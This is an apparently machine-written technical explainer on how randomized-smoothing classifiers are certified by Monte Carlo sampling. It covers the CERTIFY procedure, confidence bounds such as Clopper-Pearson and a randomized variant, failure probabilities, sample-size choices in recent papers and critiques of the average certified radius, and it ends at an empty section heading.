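# Monte Carlo estimation, abstention and sampling cost in smoothed classifiers

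## Why a smoothed classifier has to be estimated by sampling

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. Neural networks label ordinary photographs accurately, but an attacker who can alter the pixels slightly can usually flip the label with a change no person would notice. Researchers proposed many defences against these adversarial perturbations, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. Smoothing is a certified defence, which means it supplies a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the label, whatever the attack. The proof requires a probability that nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network of useful size. One has to estimate it by running the network on many noisy copies of the input and counting how often it gives each label.

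The usual measure of a perturbation's size is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

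### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

The construction starts from an ordinary model f, the base classifier, which takes an input x (a list of d numbers) and returns one class. From f one defines a second classifier g, the smoothed classifier:

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return when random noise ε is added to x. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each coordinate of ε is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Whoever sets up the classifier chooses σ, the noise level, once and uses it for every input.

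The top-class probability p_A is the chance that f returns its most likely class under the noise, and the runner-up probability p_B is the chance that it returns the second most likely class. If f labels 99% of all possible noisy copies of a photograph "cat" and the other 1% "fox", then p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and g(x) is "cat". The smoothed classifier g has no weights of its own and is defined by how f behaves across all noisy copies of x.

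The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector has a norm of about 194, while the certified perturbations have norms around 1. An attacker who shifts x shifts the centre of the distribution of noisy images, and the most this can change the shares of "cat" and "fox" depends only on the length of the shift relative to σ. Smoothing requires f to classify very noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues train it on images with the same noise added.

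### The certified radius

Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every perturbation with L2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. Φ(z) is the share of the area under the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies to the left of z, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a position. Half of the area lies to the left of 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. For the cat photograph at σ = 0.5, R is therefore 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

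The class probabilities add up to 1, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A gives the shorter formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which most of the literature uses. This radius is positive only when p_A is above one half.

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, regardless of its architecture or smoothness. It is also tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its label under that perturbation.

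The theorem is useful for sampling because it still holds when the true p_A is replaced by a smaller number and the true p_B by a larger one. The radius shrinks but remains valid. Suppose the true p_A is 0.99 and σ = 0.5. Using 0.98 gives a certified radius of 1.03, which is a little pessimistic, while using 0.999 gives 1.55, a certificate that is false for some base classifiers. The overestimate also causes the larger error, because Φ⁻¹ climbs very steeply near 1. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) points out that, at σ = 1, moving p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as moving it from 0 to 0.76.

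### Why nobody can compute p_A exactly

p_A is the share of the Gaussian noise around x that falls in the region where f returns the top class. If f is simple enough, this share has a formula. A linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = sign(wᵀx + b), has a flat boundary, so only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and p_A = Φ(|wᵀx + b| / (σ‖w‖)). The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is then |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖, which is exactly the distance from x to the boundary. This confirms that the radius formula is no looser than it has to be. Cohen and colleagues work through this case and also show that g and f coincide, so smoothing a linear classifier gains nothing.

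A deep network's decision regions have boundaries shaped by many layers of nonlinear operations, and the class probabilities, which are integrals of the Gaussian density over those regions, have no known closed form. Computing them on a grid is also infeasible, since even two values per coordinate would require 2 to the power 150,528 runs of the network for one photograph. The label g(x) can't be computed exactly either, because it depends on these probabilities. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem with an earlier form of smoothing in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. They observed that if the expected output could be computed analytically, the certificates would be deterministic, with no failure probability.

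What anyone can do is draw noise, run f, and look at the result. Fix a class c before drawing anything. Draw n noise vectors independently, run f on the n noisy copies, and write down 1 whenever f returns c and 0 otherwise. Every entry is 1 with the same probability p = P(f(x + ε) = c), and the entries are independent of one another. The number k of votes for c therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

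P(k votes for c) = C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k of the n copies voted for c. No approximation enters here, and f can be as complicated as one likes. The vote share k/n scatters around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.99 that is about 0.003 with 1,000 votes and 0.0003 with 100,000. The dimension of the input does not appear in the formula, and this is why sampling works where a grid does not.

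The class must be fixed before drawing the samples used to estimate its probability. Suppose f returns either of two classes with probability one half each. In ten draws, the class with more votes gets 6.2 on average and never fewer than five, so choosing that class and then treating its count as binomial overestimates its probability on average. The standard procedure avoids this bias by choosing the class with one batch of noisy copies and counting its votes in a fresh batch.

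The raw vote share is not a safe substitute for p_A. If 1,000 copies all vote "cat", the share is 1, Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, and the formula would certify that nothing can change the label. The procedure instead needs a lower confidence bound, which is computed from the votes and has only a small, preset chance of exceeding the true probability.

### Two tasks, and what the failure probability refers to

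Certification needs far more votes than prediction because it has to estimate the leading class's probability, p_A, which determines the radius, while prediction only has to identify the leading class. At σ = 0.5, the true radius is 1.16 for an input with p_A = 0.99 and 1.55 for one with p_A = 0.999. A few dozen votes make the label obvious for both inputs, but a hundred votes hardly distinguish them, because all hundred agree about 37% of the time for the first and about 90% of the time for the second. Lecuyer and colleagues found 25 draws enough in practice to predict and typically needed 300 to certify, for radii much smaller than those in later work. Cohen and colleagues used as few as 100 for prediction and 100,000 for certification.

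The gap in sampling between prediction and certification is tolerable because the two tasks often happen at different times. A developer can certify a test set once, to learn how much accuracy the classifier keeps under any attack of a given size, and then use fewer samples for each prediction in service. An application that must know whether each answer is certified, for example to pass doubtful ones to a person, has to run certification every time.

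Both tasks have a failure probability α, usually 0.001. With probability at least 1 − α, the prediction procedure either returns g(x) or abstains, meaning it returns no label because the vote is too close. The certification procedure, also with probability at least 1 − α, either abstains or returns a class and a radius within which g returns that class.

The input, f and p_A are all fixed, though p_A is unknown, and only the noise is random. Setting α = 0.001 therefore means that if we ran the whole procedure many times on the same input, with new noise each time, at most one run in a thousand would produce a false certificate on average. It does not mean that one input in a thousand is vulnerable, or that an attack has a one in a thousand chance of working. Across a test set of 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten. In practice it is probably lower, because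 an overestimate of p_A makes a certificate false only if g changes its label inside the inflated radius, and the formula already assumes the least favourable f. The theorem itself has no failure probability. Lecuyer and colleagues likewise note that the uncertainty in their version comes only from the sampling, and that more samples can make it as small as one likes.

A label is "wrong" in this sense if it differs from g(x), whether or not g(x) is the photograph's true label. A certificate can therefore be valid even when g misclassifies the photograph.

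### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Sampling cannot determine this exactly for the smoothed classifier g, so Cohen and colleagues report approximate certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the sampling procedure labels correctly and certifies at radius r. They show how to convert this into a bound on g's certified accuracy that holds with high probability, and find the difference negligible when α is small.

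Certified accuracy is a curve, with one value for each r, and two curves often cross. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, therefore also reported the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set with every misclassified input counted as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Their figures for the noise-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, show both measures together:

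| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.416 |
| 0.50 | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% | 0% | 0.491 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 21% | 14% | 5% | 0.458 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small radii. The zeros in the top row come from the sampling, because even a unanimous vote of n copies can certify only a limited radius.

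That limit also affects ACR, and Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the measure. In one of their examples, the test set has two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is right on half the inputs with p_A = 1. A second classifier is right on every input with p_A = 0.9. With 50 samples per input, the constant classifier has the higher ACR, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 samples it has the lower ACR, 0.750 against 0.756. With 200 samples it is ahead again, 0.913 against 0.909, and it stays ahead with larger samples. ACR is a bad way to compare training methods because it can rank a useless classifier first and its ranking can change with the number of samples.

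The objection is weaker when the base classifier stays the same and only the sampling changes. A fall in ACR then reflects radius lost to the sampling, although most of that loss will come from inputs with p_A near 1.

### How the procedure became standard

Several groups had added random noise to inputs as a defence before 2018, but without proofs. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first certificates by borrowing from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much the output of a randomised computation can reveal about any one record in a database. They treated pixels as records and estimated average class scores, whereas later work counts votes. Their method, PixelDP, produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) counted votes under Gaussian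 noise and derived a radius more than twice as large when p_A and p_B are far apart, using 95% confidence intervals for the two probabilities. Cohen and colleagues then proved the tight radius and published the two-batch procedure with 100,000 estimation samples and α = 0.001. Sun and colleagues describe this procedure as the field's most widely used certification algorithm and its settings as standard. Researchers have complained about the computation it requires ever since. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) lists heavy computation at inference among the main obstacles to using smoothing at scale, and attributes it to the sampling.

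## The standard certification procedure, step by step

Cohen and colleagues called their certification procedure CERTIFY. It takes the base classifier f, the input x, the noise level σ, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and the failure probability α. It runs as follows:

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of x, run f on each, and count the votes for every class.
2. Pick the class with the most votes. Call it ĉ.
3. Draw n fresh noisy copies, run f on each, and let k be the number of votes for ĉ.
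4. From k, n and α, compute a lower confidence bound p_low on the probability that f returns ĉ under the noise.
5. If p_low is above 1/2, return ĉ and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

Cohen and colleagues set n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, so one certificate takes 100,100 forward passes, each a run of f on one noisy copy of the input. The procedure uses the 100 selection samples only to choose a candidate class and computes the radius from the 100,000 estimation samples alone.

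Any fixed processing between the noise and the network counts as part of f. Many implementations clip noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1 before running the network, and the guarantee still holds because the theorem holds for any f.

Step 4 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is derived directly from the binomial distribution. It counts every vote for another class as a vote against ĉ, so 1,000 votes spread over fifty other classes lower the bound as much as 1,000 votes all for one class.

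Step 5 rests on two facts. If f returns ĉ with probability above 1/2, all other classes together have less than 1/2, so ĉ is the class that the smoothed classifier g returns. The radius then comes from asking how much a shift of the input by δ can lower that probability. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst base classifier consistent with p_low has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability of ĉ at x + δ is

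Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_low) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and this stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_low). The certificate therefore needs no information about the other classes. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes this as the approach of the most prominent implementations: they guess the top class from a small batch and certify the radius within which its probability stays above 0.5.

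### A worked example

If σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 estimation votes go to "cat", the observed share is 0.99. With α = 0.001, the lower confidence bound is about 0.989, and the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.989), or about 1.145. If the true probability were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.163. The allowance for sampling error therefore reduces the radius by 0.018, or 1.6%.

Tightening α to one in a million would lower the radius only slightly, to about 1.135 for the same votes. This fits the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, where certified accuracy changed little as they varied α.

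The class "cat" needs about 50,490 of the 100,000 votes before the bound exceeds 1/2. With 50,400 votes it has a majority, but the procedure abstains, because a class with a true probability of exactly 1/2 would get at least that many votes too often.

The denominator in step 4 must be the number of copies drawn, including any whose votes the implementation discards. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports that the released code for AuditVotes, a smoothing method with an extension to images, discards low-confidence predictions before counting and then sets n to the number of remaining votes. Suppose 60,000 of 100,000 copies survive this filter and all vote "cat". Using n = 60,000 gives a bound of 0.9999 and, at σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.84, whereas n = 100,000 gives a bound of 0.595 and a radius of 0.12. The theorem does not support the larger radius, because it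 concerns the share of all the noise for which f returns "cat".

### Why the guarantee holds

Proposition 2 of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, if CERTIFY returns a class ĉ and radius R, then g returns ĉ at every x + δ with ‖δ‖ < R.

Once the selection batch has picked ĉ, the probability p = P(f(x + ε) = ĉ) is fixed but unknown. The estimation batch is independent of the selection batch, so k follows a binomial distribution with n draws and success probability p. The lower confidence bound p_low is therefore at most p with probability at least 1 − α.

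Suppose p_low is at most p. If p_low is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains. If p_low is above 1/2, then p is too, so ĉ is the top class and every other class has probability at most 1 − p_low. The theorem, with p_low in place of p_A and 1 − p_low in place of p_B, then gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). A false certificate can therefore arise only when p_low exceeds p, which happens with probability at most α.

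This argument works for every class the selection batch might have picked, so it also holds on average over the picks, which completes the proof.

The guarantee does not depend on n₀, because the proof only requires that ĉ be chosen without using the estimation votes. One could pick ĉ from a single noisy copy, or by running f on the clean image, and the certificates would be just as sound. A worse rule for picking ĉ would only make the procedure abstain more often.

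Proposition 2 covers one input at a time. For a whole test set, Cohen and colleagues turn approximate certified accuracy into a guaranteed figure as follows. Let Y be the number of test inputs, out of m, that CERTIFY labels correctly and certifies at radius r. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the certified accuracy of g itself is at least

(1/(1 − α)) × (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

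With α and ρ both at 0.001, the correction is about 0.2 percentage points for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and about one point for the 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified. This lowers their headline ImageNet figure of 49% at radius 0.5 to a guaranteed 48%. A little under half of the ImageNet correction comes from the last term, which depends only on ρ and the size of the test set.

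### When the selection batch picks the wrong class

Suppose the 100 selection votes favour "fox" when the true top class is "cat". The probability of "fox" is then at most 1/2, because "cat" is at least as likely and the two probabilities sum to at most 1. The procedure certifies "fox" only if its lower bound is above 1/2, and therefore above the true probability, which happens with probability at most α. With α = 0.001, a wrong pick leads to abstention at least 99.9% of the time.

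A wrong pick does not raise the overall chance of a false certificate above α either, because that chance is at most α whether the pick is right or wrong.

If the selection step picks the wrong class, the procedure loses a certificate that it might have earned with a better pick. Cohen and colleagues chose a small n₀ because they observed that f usually puts most of its weight on one class. The table below shows how often a small selection batch picks the wrong class when only two classes receive votes, which is the worst case for a given p_A. A tie counts as half a miss. The last column gives the true radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) at σ = 0.5, which is the largest radius that a wrong pick can lose.

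| True p_A | Wrong pick, n₀ = 20 | Wrong pick, n₀ = 100 | True radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 33% | 16% | 0.06 |
| 0.60 | 19% | 2.2% | 0.13 |
| 0.65 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.19 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 0.002% | 0.26 |

With 100 selection samples, selecting the wrong class is common only for inputs whose certified radius would have been tiny. Raising n₀, the number of selection samples, to 1,000 would recover a few certificates with radii near zero and increase the total number of samples by less than 1%. With only 20 selection samples, the procedure also loses certificates for inputs that would have had a useful radius.

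### What happens if one batch does both jobs

The selection batch is separate because the proof fails if the same n votes are used both to pick the winner and to bound its probability. The winner's count would then be biased upwards, as in the earlier example of ten draws from two equally likely classes. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021), which extends CERTIFY to models that label every pixel of an image, also uses two sets of samples because this bias would invalidate its statistical test.

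The bias can be severe. Suppose f returns each of 1,000 classes with probability 0.001. In 100,000 votes, each class gets 100 on average, but the class with the most votes usually gets more than 130. A 99.9% lower bound computed from that class's count exceeds the true probability in about 60% of runs, when it should do so in at most 0.1%.

CERTIFY would still not return a false certificate in this example, because a share of 0.13% is far below 1/2. The rule in step 5 limits the harm of reusing the votes. The short calculation below shows by how much, and is given in full because it does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

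Let m be the smallest number of votes for which the lower bound exceeds 1/2. Because the bound is valid, a class with a true probability of exactly 1/2 gets m or more votes with probability at most α. For any sensible α, this means m must be more than half of n, so at most one class can reach m votes, and that class has the most votes. So the single-batch procedure certifies a class exactly when that class gets at least m votes.

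Let h(p) be the chance that a class with true probability p gets at least m of the n votes. Its slope is

h′(p) = n · C(n − 1, m − 1) · p^(m−1) · (1 − p)^(n−m).

This slope increases until p reaches (m − 1)/(n − 1), which is at least 1/2 because m is more than half of n. So h is convex between 0 and 1/2 and lies on or below the line joining its endpoints. Since h(0) = 0 and h(1/2) ≤ α, we have h(p) ≤ 2pα for every p up to 1/2.

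There are two situations to check:

- If no class has a true probability above 1/2, assume the worst, that every certificate is false. The chance of certifying class c is at most 2p_cα. The probabilities p_c add up to 1, so the chance of certifying any class is at most 2α.
- If one class has probability p_A above 1/2, a certificate for it is false only when its bound exceeds p_A, which has chance at most α. The other classes together add at most 2(1 − p_A)α. The total is (3 − 2p_A)α, which is less than 2α.

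Reusing the batch therefore at most doubles the failure probability, however many classes there are. The factor of 2 cannot be improved in general, because two classes that both have probability 1/2 can each reach m votes with probability close to α, but never in the same run. For example, with n = 200 and α = 0.001, the threshold m is 123 votes. A class with probability 1/2 reaches it in about 0.07% of runs, so two such classes produce a certificate in about 0.14% of runs, which is between α (0.1%) and 2α (0.2%).

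For almost all inputs, the increase is far smaller. With 100,000 votes, a runner-up with a true probability of 0.495 reaches the threshold less than once in a billion runs. Even with 500 votes, a runner-up at 0.45 does so less than once in ten million runs. The extra failures come from inputs where the two leading classes are almost tied.

The fix is to run step 4 with α/2 instead of α. In the worked example, this lowers the radius from 1.145 to 1.144 and removes the need for the 100 selection samples, so the choice between one batch and two hardly matters at the default settings. With few samples, a single batch at α/2 does better. For an input with p_A = 0.7, the procedure with 20 selection samples and 200 estimation samples abstains in nearly 4% of runs, mostly because it selects the wrong class, while a single batch of 200 at α/2 abstains in less than 1%.

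Two recent papers describe a single batch without this correction. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to models that take an image and a text prompt and produce text. A second model sorts each answer into a class, such as harmful or harmless. The paper's printed algorithm, labelled as adapted from Cohen and colleagues, draws n noisy copies, takes the majority class, and computes the lower bound from that class's count in the same copies. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a model to predict certified radii, does the same in a baseline that it presents as standard randomized smoothing. By the argument above, a stated α of 0.001 guarantees only a failure probability of at most 0.002 in both cases, so the stated guarantee is slightly wrong.

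The argument depends on requiring the bound to exceed 1/2, so it does not cover a method that bounds the runner-up separately and certifies classes with probabilities below 1/2.

### Settings in recent papers

Most later work keeps the structure of CERTIFY and changes the sample sizes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes typical practice as a small pilot batch to identify the class, followed by a much larger one for the Clopper–Pearson bound. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, says the procedure usually takes 100,000 forward passes per input.

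Papers from 2026 often use far fewer. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a language model that classifies network traffic. It uses 20 selection samples and 200 estimation samples. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, work on perceptual hashes, which are short codes that stay similar when an image changes slightly, so that a platform can recognise re-uploads of a known picture. Their settings, and those of the other papers, are as follows:

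| Source | Task | Selection samples n₀ | Estimation samples n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 100 | 100,000 |
| *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* | Recertifying a released CIFAR-10 model | 100 | 10,000 |
| Sun, Kim and colleagues | Matching perceptual hashes | 100 | 5,000 |
| *RRISE* (baseline) | Small images | none, same batch | 500 to 10,000 |
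| *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* | Network intrusion detection | 20 | 200 |

The failure probability has changed much less than the sample sizes. Sun, Kim and colleagues, *RRISE* and the intrusion-detection paper all use α = 0.001, as Cohen and colleagues did.

A small n is reasonable when the radii of interest are small relative to σ. The radii in the intrusion-detection paper are at most 0.15 and σ is at least 0.25, so about 165 votes out of 200 are enough to certify them.

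Sun, Kim and colleagues use CERTIFY unchanged to decide whether two images match. Their base classifier takes a stored reference image and a query image, and answers "match" if their hashes are close enough and "no match" otherwise. They add noise with σ = 0.10 to both images, pick the answer from 100 noisy pairs, and bound its probability using 5,000 fresh noisy pairs. The attacker can alter only the query, so the change to the pair has the same length as the change to the query, and the usual radius applies directly. They state that the guarantee holds for each pair separately.

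They report a mean certified radius of about 0.3 across eight hashes, after also adding a small protective perturbation to each reference image before publication. For seven of the eight, the figure is exactly 0.2993, the largest radius that 5,000 votes can certify at σ = 0.10, which requires every vote to agree. This value therefore reflects the noise level and sample size, and can't show which of those seven hashes is more robust. One of them, C-PDQ, has the same radius even though it matched every pair of unrelated images in their test, which makes it useless for telling pictures apart. With 100,000 estimation samples, unanimous votes would have given a radius of 0.38.

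## Confidence bounds for the top-class probability

Step 4 of CERTIFY turns a count of votes into a number p_low that exceeds the true probability p with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues require only this of p_low, so the certificate stays valid with any formula that meets the condition. The formulas differ in how far below the vote share they place p_low. Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, a slightly lower bound there can shrink the radius considerably.

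### Inverting the binomial tail

The Clopper–Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934, comes from a series of hypothesis tests. Suppose k of n noisy copies voted for the candidate class. Take any value q and ask how likely k or more votes would be if q were the true probability. If the answer is α or less, reject q. The chance of k or more votes rises with q, so the test rejects all small values up to some point and none beyond it. That point is the bound:

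p_low = the smallest q for which P(Binomial(n, q) ≥ k) is not below α.

For example, suppose 9 of 10 copies vote "cat" and α = 0.05. The chance of nine or more "cat" votes is 0.011 if q = 0.5 and 0.046 if q = 0.6, so the test rejects both values. At q = 0.7 the chance is 0.149, so the test does not reject 0.7. The chance reaches 0.05 at q = 0.606, which is the lower bound.

The bound is valid because it exceeds the true p only when the test rejects p. The test rejects only when the count reaches a threshold for that p, which is set so that the chance of reaching it is at most α.

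No deterministic lower bound that rises with the vote count can exceed the Clopper–Pearson bound at any count. Suppose one did at some count k, and let the true p lie between the two bounds. The higher bound would then exceed p whenever the count is k or more. Because p is above the Clopper–Pearson bound at k, this happens with probability greater than α, so the higher bound does not hold with confidence 1 − α. Voráček likewise describes the Clopper–Pearson intervals as the shortest possible deterministic ones.

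### The Beta form and the unanimous vote

Software doesn't need to search for the crossing point. Imagine drawing n random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, and counting a vote whenever a number falls below q. There are at least k votes exactly when the k-th smallest number is below q. The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows a known distribution, Beta(k, n − k + 1), so the chance of k or more votes equals the share of that distribution lying below q. The bound is therefore its α-quantile, the point with a share α of the distribution below it:

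p_low = the α-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and 0 if k = 0.

Sun, Kim and colleagues give the bound in this form for their hash matcher. The case k = 0 must be defined separately because the Beta distribution requires a positive first parameter.

When all n copies agree, the formula becomes very simple. The chance of n votes out of n is qⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives

p_low = α^(1/n).

When all n votes go to the top class, the lower confidence bound on its probability is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, the bound is 0.933 for 100 votes and 0.99993 for 100,000. A unanimous vote gives the highest bound that n samples can produce, so it determines the radius cap, the largest radius that n samples can certify.

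Cohen and colleagues compute the bound with proportion_confint, a function in the Python library statsmodels, and pass it 2α instead of α. The function returns a two-sided interval and divides the failure probability equally between the two ends. CERTIFY uses only the lower end, so passing 2α gives that end a failure probability of α.

Passing α without doubling it would be safe but would slightly reduce the radius, from 1.906 to 1.894 for 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5. Doubling α when computing the Beta quantile directly is a worse mistake, because the bound can then fail with probability 0.002 instead of the certificate's stated 0.001.

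### Coverage, and why the bound is conservative

The coverage of a bound at a given p is the probability that the bound does not exceed p when p is the true value. A valid bound has coverage of at least 1 − α at every p. Textbooks often call the Clopper–Pearson interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation, but its coverage is usually higher than 1 − α.

Voráček shows this with n = 2 and α = 0.05, where the bound can take only three values: 0 for no votes, 0.025 for one vote and 0.224 for two. If the true p is 0.1, the bound exceeds it only after two votes, which has probability 0.1² = 0.01, so the coverage is 0.99. As p rises, two votes become more likely and the coverage falls, reaching 0.95 just below 0.224. Above 0.224 the coverage jumps to 1, since no outcome can produce a bound that high.

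The same thing happens with more votes. There are n + 1 possible counts, so the coverage can equal 1 − α for at most n + 1 values of p. Voráček plots the case n = 100 with α = 0.001, where the coverage is 1 for every p above about 0.93. Below that, the bound can still fail much less often than α allows. At p = 0.912, only a unanimous vote gives too high a bound, and this happens with probability 0.0001, a tenth of α.

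Unused failure probability makes the bound lower than necessary. At the usual sample size, this hardly matters in the middle of the range, because the bounds for neighbouring counts are close together. At σ = 0.5, going from 99,000 to 99,001 votes out of 100,000 adds about 0.0002 to the radius. The steps are much larger near the top, where going from 99,999 to 100,000 votes adds 0.036. The unused probability therefore reduces the radius most for inputs with p_A close to 1, which also have the largest radii.

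### Adding one random number

Voráček removes the waste with a randomized version of the bound, in the spirit of a construction that the statistician W. L. Stevens published in 1950. Along with the votes, the procedure draws one extra number W, uniform between 0 and 1. It then counts only a fraction W of the chance of getting exactly k votes:

p_low = the smallest q for which P(Binomial(n, q) > k) + W · P(Binomial(n, q) = k) is not below α.

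The randomized bound equals the ordinary bound for k votes when W = 1 and the ordinary bound for k + 1 votes when W = 0. Other values of W give a bound between these two, so the randomized bound is never lower than the ordinary bound for k votes.

The bound's coverage is exactly 1 − α for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Let T be the left-hand side of the condition when q equals the true p. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into n + 1 segments, one for each possible count, ordered from the largest count to the smallest, with each segment as long as its count's probability. The observed count determines the segment, and W picks a uniformly random point within it. T is the position of that point, so T is uniform between 0 and 1. The bound exceeds p when T is below α, which happens with probability exactly α.

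Voráček also proves that no valid bound can beat this one, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. Given two possible explanations of some data, the lemma gives the test most likely to reject the first when the second is true, among all tests that wrongly reject the first with probability at most α. That test rejects the first explanation when the data are sufficiently more probable under the second.

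The test here compares a vote probability q with a larger probability p. A higher count of top-class votes is stronger evidence for p, so the most powerful test rejects q when the count is high. A whole-number threshold usually can't make the chance of a false rejection exactly α, so at the borderline count the test rejects q with some fixed probability. The randomized bound uses this test, which is the same for every p above q. If an input's true radius is larger than some target, no other valid bound computed from the same n votes is more likely to certify the target.

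Cohen and colleagues use the same lemma to prove the radius formula, with Gaussian noise around x and Gaussian noise around x + δ as the two explanations.

### What the extra number does to a unanimous vote

If all n copies agree, no count is higher, so the condition becomes W · qⁿ = α and the bound is

p_low = (α/W)^(1/n).

If W is α or smaller, no q below 1 satisfies the condition, so the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. This happens with probability α. The table shows the certified radius for 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

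| Value drawn for W | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary bound) | 1.906 |
| 0.5 | 1.919 |
| 0.1 | 1.955 |
| 0.01 | 2.037 |
| 0.002 | 2.173 |
| 0.001 or less | infinite |

Half of all draws add less than 0.013 to the radius. Certifying a radius of 2.0, which is impossible with the ordinary bound at these settings, requires a W below 0.024. Voráček compares the two bounds on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a pretrained network at σ = 0.12. The certified-accuracy curves differ most at the largest radii, where the ordinary bound causes the sudden drop to zero often seen in such plots.

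The infinite radius is awkward in practice because a single image that gets one makes the average certified radius of the test set infinite. If 3,000 images in the set receive unanimous votes, about three of them will get an infinite radius on average.

### Is a certificate that depends on a coin toss acceptable?

The argument for accepting the randomized bound is that the certificate is already random. Two runs of CERTIFY on the same photograph use different noise and usually return slightly different radii. The guarantee covers the procedure, averaged over its random draws, and W is one more draw. The randomized bound meets the same guarantee as the ordinary one and never gives a smaller radius from the same votes.

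The objection is that W, unlike the noise, carries no information about the classifier, so two laboratories could obtain identical votes and report different radii. If W is 0.01, a unanimous vote gives a bound that can be too high with probability up to 10%, because a unanimous vote can have that probability when the true p is just below the bound. If W is below 0.001, the procedure certifies that no perturbation of any size can change the label, which is not credible for a neural network. The 0.1% failure probability is an average over all draws of W, and anyone who sees W can tell whether their own certificate is more or less reliable than that.

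Replacing every W below 0.01 with 0.01 partly fixes this, and the procedure remains valid because raising W always lowers the bound. Its coverage is then slightly above 1 − α for some p, and the largest radius in the table becomes 2.037. The randomized bound is reasonable for a curve over a whole test set, where the draws average out. When a single decision depends on a certificate, the ordinary bound is better because anyone with the vote count can check it, and its radius is only about 0.01 or 0.02 smaller in a typical unanimous case.

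Anyone using the randomized bound must draw W only once, before seeing the votes. Drawing ten values and keeping the smallest raises the failure probability from 0.1% to nearly 1% for inputs with p_A just below 1. With unlimited redraws, every unanimous vote would eventually give an infinite radius. Storing the random seed with the certificate lets others check that W was not redrawn.

Even when W is fixed in advance, it must be drawn at random, separately for each input. Setting W = 0.5 for every input would give a unanimous vote the bound (2α)^(1/n), which can fail with probability close to 2α. If a whole test set shared one random W, each certificate would still be valid by itself, but the failures would be correlated. Cohen and colleagues' formula for turning approximate certified accuracy into a guaranteed figure would then no longer apply, because it assumes that runs on different inputs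 are independent.

### Hoeffding, Bernstein and the normal approximation

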